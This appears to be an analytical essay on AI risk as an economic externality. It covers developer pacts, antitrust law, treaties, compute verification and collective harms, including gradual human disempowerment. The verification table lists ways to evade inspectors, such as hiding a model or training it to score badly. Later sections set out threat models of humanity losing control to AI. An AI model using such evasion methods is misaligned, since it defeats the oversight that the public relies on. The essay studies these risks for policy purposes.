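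A conditional promise can still be useful, because a developer that says it will be careful as long as others are gives them a reason to stay careful. This is how repeated dealings sustain promises. But if every developer had a clause like OpenAI's and could relax a little whenever another did, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them, as in a weakest-link good, where the lowest stretch of wall limits everyone's protection.

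Some pledges have never faced a clear test. OpenAI promised to pause development if a model reached its "critical" level of risk, until it could build better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed that level, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Axios reports that the breach did lead OpenAI to pause its own model training for a time. A company that decides for itself when its promise applies gives its rivals little assurance, even if it decides honestly.

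### Antitrust law

Developers that agree to slow down together may also break the law. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem too, in which the companies would all be better off if they stopped but their customers benefit because they can't. Antitrust law exists to prevent companies from agreeing to stop. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading developers to delay their next models would keep better products from customers.

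Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Compensating a follower for holding back could be legally riskier still. In 2013 the Court ruled that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug.

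Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's main carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to ensure that none of them introduced the equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without a trial and accepted a ban on such agreements. A pact among AI developers on when to introduce a costly safeguard could also be used to delay it.

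Companies can do several things without much legal risk. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. They can agree on how to test models while each decides when to release its own, though a court would probably look closely if the tests shut out competitors. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying. The framework that the New York letter asked developers to negotiate among themselves would carry more legal risk.

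Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, or a regulator could impose the limit itself. Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for a common rule made by government, and helps explain why the July signers made their request to the federal government. But it doesn't explain why companies hold back so little on their own.

### Agreements between states

A national rule binds only the developers within its reach. Governments then face the same problem as developers, because each government tends to weigh the harm to its own citizens and the business it might lose, and to ignore most of the harm abroad.

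Suppose two countries are each considering a safety rule that would cost 30. If both adopt it, each avoids 50 of expected harm. If only one does, some dangerous work moves to the other country, and each avoids only 15. The country without the rule also gains business worth 10.

| | Other country regulates | Other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 20 | −15 |
| Do not regulate | 25 | 0 |

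Two countries deciding whether to regulate AI face another prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if they regulate together than if neither does, but each does best if only the other regulates. However, AI work may not always move so easily to countries with looser rules, and a large country can apply its rules to any company that wants to sell there. Askell and colleagues cite research in which competition between governments sometimes leads to stricter regulation.

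The rivalry that matters most is between the United States and China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a US developer had to wait 60 to 90 days twice a year and made no progress during each wait, it would lose four to six months a year. The real loss would be smaller because other work continues during a wait, but a lead of six to twelve months would still be too short to allow many long pauses.

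No world government exists to punish a country that breaks a treaty, so Barrett asked which treaties countries would keep in their own interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such a treaty often attracts few members when the gains from full cooperation are large. To see why, suppose there are five countries, and each one that holds back pays 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4.

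| Members of the treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each outsider if members restrict trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | – | – |

All five countries would be better off if they all joined the treaty. But if one leaves, the other four still gain 6 each by continuing, so the country that left gets 16 instead of 10. The treaty shrinks until it has three members. If one of those leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop too, and the country that left gets nothing. Setting the minimum at five members doesn't help if every country expects the other four to go ahead anyway.

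The last column assumes that each member restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 4 and leaves the member's own unchanged. Once two countries have joined, a third gains by joining, and then so do the others. The trade penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the difficulty is getting the first members to join.

Barrett thinks this is largely why the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded. It banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

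Advanced chips could play a similar part for AI, because countries need them and few companies can make them. But the United States already restricts their sale to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while the two countries negotiate over safety. If China would not get the chips even after joining a safety agreement, the restrictions give it no reason to join. They may still allow more time for safety work by lengthening the American lead.

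In one respect, cooperation on AI is easier than in Barrett's example, because only a few countries can build frontier systems. If just the United States and China matter, neither can leave an agreement and expect the other to carry on alone. The main problem for each is then checking that the other complies. So far they have agreed on much less than a treaty. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Such a hotline could build some of the trust that an assurance game requires.

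### What inspectors would have to detect

The hardest parts of an AI agreement to verify are the ones that matter most for speed.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors must see | How a cheat could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | How many chips work on one job, and for how long | Split the job between several sites |
| Share of computing power used for capability research | What each group of chips is doing | Mix research with work for customers |
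| Use of a new model to build the next one | Records of the model's work inside the company | Keep the work off the official systems |
| Capability | Test results for the strongest model, released or not | Hide the model, or train it to score badly |

Inspectors can find large data centres by their buildings and power supply, much as they can find a missile silo. Learning what the chips inside are computing is much harder. The size of a training run also doesn't reliably show how capable the resulting model is, because a better algorithm lets a developer get more out of the same chips, and inspectors can't see algorithms from outside.

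Inspectors also have to work quickly. If rivals are only a few months apart, a violation that takes a year to find may decide the race before anyone can respond. Companies and armies are reluctant to give inspectors the access they need, because someone who can see what a data centre is computing may be able to steal the model.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends building verification tools before anyone has to decide whether to slow down. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a group with industry to test verification methods on real hardware and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the Center to receive at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the maximum it was due to receive in 2026.

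IFP proposes that governments first specify which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and act only if a developer crosses that threshold. They would then give the developer incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or to products for customers. This lowers the cost of holding back, because the computers keep earning money. But inspectors would have to tell one kind of computing from another, which is harder than checking that a data centre has been switched off.

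IFP also recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without their help. An agreement with China would then depend less on what China chose to disclose. The agencies could probably count data centres this way, but would find it much harder to detect whether a new model was being used to develop its successor.

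## Harms that no single developer causes

Courts, tax offices and inspectors all need someone to act against, but critics of the economic approach argue that many of the harms to expect from AI have no obvious culprit. These collective harms affect a group or institution, or result from many actors together, and nobody can trace them to a single act or victim. Some fit easily into the theory of externalities, while others fit badly or not at all.

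### A cent from everyone

Suppose a company uses AI to write a friendly sales message to each of 300 million people. Deleting it takes 1.2 seconds, which is worth one cent to someone who values their time at $30 an hour, so the company does $3 million of harm. If a thousand companies do the same, each person loses 20 minutes, worth $10, and the total harm is $3 billion. Yet nobody sues, because suing any one company would cost far more than the cent a person could recover.

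*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal article on AI in the European Union, gives two more reasons why people don't complain. They often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them, and many agree to a practice because they get something in return. A company can then use one person's data to target someone else who never agreed.

A tax solves this problem because nobody has to sue. If the government charges a cent per message, it can make each sender pay for the $3 million of harm it causes without having to find the 300 million victims. A class action, which combines many small claims in one lawsuit, can also deter companies, though distributing the damages may cost more than they are worth. Economists since Pigou have applied the same reasoning to smoke that slightly dirties every house in a city, so the theory already covers small harms to many people.

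The cent is harder to measure. If a researcher asked people what they would pay to avoid one message, many would say zero, even if they would gladly pay $10 to avoid all thousand. Multiplying their answer by a thousand would still give zero, so the regulator has to value the messages together and divide by a thousand.

*Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) gives a moral argument for counting this way. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that turns up every victim's machine by one tiny step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects didn't count, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd.

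Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with his conclusion but calls his main arguments for it "highly questionable", including the claim that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it can get a figure by valuing the whole harm and dividing it.

### Harm that begins at a threshold

Now suppose people tolerate the messages until 600 companies are sending them, and then stop opening anything from a sender they don't know. They miss safety recalls and letters from new doctors, and the loss comes to $3 billion. If all thousand companies are already sending messages, no company can change anything by stopping alone. Each company's marginal harm is therefore zero, so a tax equal to that harm would also be zero.

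Some philosophers reply that a company should count the chance that its decision tips the balance. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) starts with the easy case of a factory owner whose waste poisons a girl downstream who would otherwise have lived. He argues that cases with many contributors are not so different. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25. On average, buying a chicken adds one chicken to the orders.

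A company with no idea how many others are sending messages can reason in the same way. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the company that takes the total to 600, and a thousandth of $3 billion is $3 million. But the answer changes greatly if it has some idea of what the others are doing. The last three rows of the table assume that the other companies decide independently.

| What a company believes about the other 999 | Chance that it tips the balance | Expected harm it adds |
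|---|---|---|
| Any number of them may be sending, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | $3 million |
| Each is 60% likely to send | 1 in 39 | $77 million |
| Each is 65% likely to send | 1 in 9,200 | $330,000 |
| Each is 70% likely to send | 3 in a trillion | 1 cent |

The reply therefore works when nobody knows whether the threshold is near, but not when everyone knows that the total is far beyond it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. Her later article *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* develops the idea that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. This idea may give a company a moral reason to stop, but a tax office can't use it to calculate a tax.

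Economists have a better answer: limit the number of senders. Suppose the companies' gains from sending messages are spread evenly between $10,000 and $10 million. The government issues 599 permits and lets the companies trade them.

| Policy | Companies sending | Gain to the companies | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a tax equal to today's marginal harm of zero | 1,000 | $5.0 billion | $3 billion | $2.0 billion |
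| A complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 599 tradable permits | 599 | $4.2 billion | 0 | $4.2 billion |

The permits would trade at about $4 million, the most any company without one would pay. A tax just above that level would have the same effect, but the government would have to guess the companies' gains. If it guessed slightly too low, the tax would let in the 600th sender and the whole harm would occur.

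Regulators rarely know where a threshold lies. If this one is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, each extra sender has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the $3 billion harm. That adds $3 million in expected harm, so an ordinary tax of $3 million per company works again. Uncertainty can make a voluntary agreement fail, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but it is less of a problem for a government that can tax everyone. Taxes or permits can work even when there is a threshold, if the government acts in time. If people never go back to opening messages from strangers, permits issued after the 600th sender has started will not undo the harm.

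### Lost wages and bargaining power

Many people who worry about AI worry most about losing their jobs, a harm that textbook theory treats differently from pollution. Take a translator who earns $60,000 and could earn $45,000 in her next-best job. AI can do her work for $35,000. If her employer switches to AI, she loses $15,000, while the employer and its customers gain $25,000. They could compensate her in full and still be $10,000 better off.

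The translator's loss is a pecuniary externality because it reaches her only through the lower price of translation. If the government taxed the AI by the $15,000 she loses, the AI would cost $50,000. She could then keep her job by accepting slightly less than that, and society would forgo the gain of $10,000. The textbook advice is to let the employer switch and have the government compensate her if it thinks she deserves it.

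Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that this advice depends on conditions that hardly any real economy meets. The gains and losses from a small price change generally don't cancel out unless people can insure against every risk and everyone has the same information. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that when these conditions fail, some combination of taxes and subsidies could usually make everyone better off, even if the government knows no more than anyone else.

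Missing insurance is one reason. Before anyone knew which jobs AI would be able to do first, workers in many occupations would have liked to insure their careers. Insurers rarely sell such policies, partly because they can't easily tell whether someone lost a job to AI or stopped trying to keep it. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar is worth a third more to the translator at $45,000 than at $60,000. Slowing the spread of AI a little leaves people in her position with more money, so it is a crude substitute for the missing insurance. Workers who didn't yet know whose jobs were at risk could all have gained by agreeing to a slowdown.

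A government can't infer from this how large the tax should be, or even whether to tax AI rather than subsidise it. In Pinter's model of diverted computing power, a charge can help in one industry and hurt in another. Paying displaced workers directly would often be better, because it replaces the missing insurance without giving up the cheaper translations.

Some effects of lost jobs are externalities even by the textbook definition. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on top of most wages, and employees pay the same rate. A worker who earns $60,000 a year therefore costs her employer $64,590. If the employer replaces her with AI that costs $62,000, it saves $2,590 a year, but the government loses $9,180 a year in payroll tax if she finds no other work. Faivre and Cen discuss taxes aimed at this loss.

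Falk and Tsoukalas argue that workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less, and that each company ignores the sales its layoffs cost other companies. If a laid-off worker cuts her spending by $20,000, and only $100 of that would have gone to her former employer, other businesses lose $19,900 in sales. The argument is strongest when demand is already weak. In a healthy economy, if AI makes translation cheaper, customers will spend much of what they save on something else.

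AI can also lower wages without replacing anyone. If the AI cost $50,000 instead of $35,000, the employer could threaten to use it and cut the translator's pay to $50,000. The employer would gain exactly what she lost. But weaker bargaining power can discourage investment. Suppose a course costs the translator $8,000 and adds $12,000 to what she produces. She will take it if she expects to keep three quarters of that $12,000, but not if she expects to keep half.

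Economists can therefore accept much of this objection by giving up the assumption that markets are complete and competitive, but this makes them somewhat less certain about policy. They still rely on a government that is willing and able to compensate the losers.

### Damage to courts, elections and shared knowledge

Smuha uses facial recognition to distinguish three kinds of harm. A biased system harms the individual it misidentifies. It also harms people of colour as a group, and this harm is the sum of the harms to the group's members. (Smuha calls only this second kind "collective harm", a narrower meaning than the one used here.) The third kind, societal harm, goes beyond the sum of harms to individuals, because even people the cameras never film have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

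Her other examples are AI that manipulates voters and AI that advises officials who don't understand it well enough to check whether its advice is lawful. A voter may consent to a company's use of her data, but she can't consent for everyone else affected by the election result. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because several companies may have built parts of the system, several people in one ministry may have decided how to use it, and many ministries may be using it at once.

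Lund's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, finds the same gap in European rules, which mostly address illegal content, technical risks and clear harm to individuals. A company can lawfully choose how its system ranks and recommends things, and many such choices can change how people behave and which businesses they find. Lund wants better enforcement of existing laws, including more access to companies' data for regulators, rather than new laws.

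An economist would call a fair court a public good. People who never go to court still benefit from it, because the threat of a lawsuit makes others keep their contracts. Anyone who damages trust in the courts therefore creates an externality, and Samuelson's condition for the efficient supply of public goods applies to courts as it does to street lighting.

Economists have even valued things that people never expect to use. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. Few of the respondents would ever visit that coast, but their median answer was about $30, which implied a total of $2.8 billion.

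But such surveys can give very misleading answers. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to have been expressing approval of saving birds rather than valuing a particular number of them. Asking people what they would pay to make an election 1% fairer would probably have the same problem, and many would refuse to answer because they think they are owed a fair election.

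The theory can therefore explain why companies do too little to protect institutions, but it can't reliably say how much protection is worth. A tax needs such a figure. A required procedure can do without one, and Smuha borrows three from environmental law:

- a public body that wants to use AI in its decisions would first publish an assessment of the effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law, and let anyone comment on it;
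- an independent agency would monitor how AI affects society as a whole;
- anyone could challenge a decision that skipped these steps, without having to prove personal harm.

Smuha admits that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests measuring its parts separately, as existing international indices do. Economists have good reason to support the monitoring agency, because its findings would be a public good. The assessments would protect less, because a ministry could publish an alarming assessment and still buy the system.

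### Losing influence one step at a time

The objections so far involve someone whose behaviour a regulator might want to stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people divide the dangers of AI too neatly into accidents and misuse. They add a third category, structural risk, which comes from the circumstances in which people make decisions. Changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce this kind of risk. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

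One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Liability and regulation can change incentives like these, so this case fits the economic theory well.

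Their military example fits less well. If AI helps one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. This could happen even if AI played no part in the fighting and every system worked as its makers intended. No court or tax office has authority over both countries.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on people to work, create and pay taxes. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these tasks, companies and governments have reasons to involve people less. Losing influence over the economy,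 culture or government also makes it harder for people to keep influence over the other two.

Schools show how this might happen. Suppose educating a child costs a government 20 and raises her lifetime earnings by 100, of which the government collects 30 in tax. Even a government that cares only about revenue will run schools. If AI reduces the rise in earnings to 50, the government collects only 15 in tax, and schools no longer pay for themselves. Each company that replaces workers with AI lowers the return on education slightly, but none breaks a law or wants schools to close. Voters could still insist on schools, but a government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to them.

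*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related danger that ends more suddenly. In its "accumulative" scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. These disruptions worsen one another. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it. Kasirzadeh thinks this could reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about extinction, because those harms could lead to extinction.

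She compares the build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission does little harm by itself. Economists' standard remedy for those emissions is a carbon tax, which relies on the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A similar tax on manipulation and surveillance would be hard to set because nobody has a common unit for measuring them.

Harms that reinforce one another are also hard to divide among the parties responsible. Suppose lost trust and unemployment each create a 1% risk of collapse alone, but a 10% risk together. Removing either one would cut the risk by 9 points, so taxes equal to marginal harm would charge for 18 points in total. That is correct for a tax, because each party should face the full effect of its own choice, but a court dividing the damages can't charge both parties nine tenths of the total.

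*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after development, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs. If so, making an individual model safer would leave most of the problem unsolved.

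### How likely is gradual disempowerment?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that people who stop earning wages can still own shares, and that AI can invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials holding most of the power, rather than everyone losing power.

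Those few would also have strong reasons to protect themselves. There might be only dozens of them, and honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, so they could probably reach an agreement. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. They also point out that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

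This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it does little to reassure the majority. The notes accept that markets and competition could take influence away from most people without anyone plotting to seize it. Shares also protect their owners only while the state enforces property rights, and formal power may not mean much in practice. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

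Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and changes in public opinion. People also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of advanced AI could transform politics before such AI exists. If the criticism is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but Jedlička expects the resulting conflict to be disruptive too.

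*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about AI risks over the following five years. On average, they gave a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would contribute to a catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% both for concentrated power and for inequality and unemployment. The survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of how likely humanity is to lose control.

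The same experts thought that AI's users and the public were most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. An economist would expect this split from an externality. The theory is less useful for choosing a remedy, because a tax or a limit depends on a government that wants to protect the public, and gradual disempowerment would change what the government wants.

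In *Economics versus Politics* (2013), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson warn that a policy which corrects a market failure can also change who holds political power. Weakening a trade union, for instance, may make wages more efficient but remove a political counterweight to employers. Economists can therefore account for the loss of influence, but only if they treat the government as part of the system. It is then not enough to work out what an impartial planner would do and ask the government to do it, as economists usually do.

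### What willingness to pay leaves out

Economists usually measure a harm by what people would pay to avoid it, which gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a city has to route noisy AI-piloted delivery drones over one of two districts of equal size. In the rich district, each resident would pay $1,000 a year for quiet. In the poor district, where incomes are a tenth as high, each would pay $100. If the city minimizes total harm measured this way, it will route the drones over the poor district, even if the noise bothers everyone equally.

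Economists can correct for this by giving extra weight to poorer people's dollars. The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies has used a formula under which a pound is worth about 20 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. With that weight, each poor resident's $100 counts as $2,000, so the drones fly over the rich district. Weighting makes the method fairer but less neutral, because choosing the weight is partly an ethical judgement.

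The answer can also depend on who owns what at the start. Someone who would pay only $100 to keep her data private might demand $700 to give up privacy she already has. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people asked for about seven times as much, on average, to give something up as they would pay to get it. If using her data is worth $300 to a company, the company should use it if it starts with the right to do so, but not if she starts with the right to keep it private. Willingness to pay therefore can't settle who should hold the right.

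Products can also trap their users. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), found that university students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Someone who looked only at the first figure would conclude that TikTok made the students better off. Economists can avoid this mistake by also asking what users would pay for everyone to leave.

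They have no such remedy when AI changes the preferences themselves. A woman might be willing to pay $50 to avoid becoming attached to an AI companion, but a year later be attached to it and willing to pay $500 to keep it. The companion harmed her by her earlier preferences but greatly benefited her by her later ones. Willingness to pay measures how strong each preference is, not whether it should count. An economist could count only the preferences she would have after careful thought, but somebody must decide what counts as careful thought. Kasirzadeh also expects AI assistants to keep adapting their persuasion to each person's responses, so AI might shape her reflections too.

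### Rights, votes, common goods and commons

Critics of the market-failure approach propose several other starting points. One is rights, which set limits that a company can't pay to exceed. Another is democratic control, under which people decide together what AI should be used for, and each person has one vote regardless of wealth.

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *Governing the Economics of the Common Good* (2023) that governments guided by market-failure theory step in too late, to repair what markets have already done. She wants governments to set goals with the people affected and shape markets towards those goals from the start. She also wants public support for companies to come with conditions, such as sharing knowledge and profits. Her "common good" differs from a public good because it includes how people decide on and pursue a goal.

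In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had successfully managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals without private owners or a government to run them, though many economists had assumed that such resources need one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Long-lasting systems like this had clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders.

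These approaches would lead to different decisions about, for example, a public online forum where programmers answer one another's questions. AI companies train their models on the answers, and programmers begin to ask the models instead. Fewer people post, and eventually nobody explains how to fix new problems, even though no company or user set out to destroy the forum.

| Approach | What it would do about the forum | Main weakness |
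|---|---|---|
| Market failure | Charge AI companies for using the answers and pay people who write new ones | Nobody knows what a future answer is worth |
| Rights | Let each contributor refuse to have her answers used for training | Contributors may agree one by one, and the forum still dies |
| Democratic control | Let voters or their representatives decide whether to preserve it | Foreign users have no vote, and most voters have never heard of it |
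| Mazzucato's common good | Make open, checkable technical knowledge a public goal, and require AI companies that receive public support to contribute to it | It needs a capable government that companies have not captured |
| Ostrom's commons | Let contributors write the rules for AI companies, which would get a warning for a first violation, then slower access, then a block | Companies can disguise their visits and keep the answers they have already copied |

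Ostrom's approach works best when participants are few and can monitor one another. Frontier developers come closer to this than the forum's users do, since there are only a handful of them. But a commons governed only by developers would mainly serve them, as their private information-sharing schemes already tend to do.

The approaches differ most if the AI models keep giving good answers without the forum. An economist who found no other lost benefits would let the forum close, much as the translator's employer switches to a cheaper method. A defender of rights would still object if the companies had used the forum's answers without permission. Under Mazzucato's approach, the question would be whether anyone outside the companies could still check what the models tell people. Under Ostrom's, the programmers who built the forum would make the decision.
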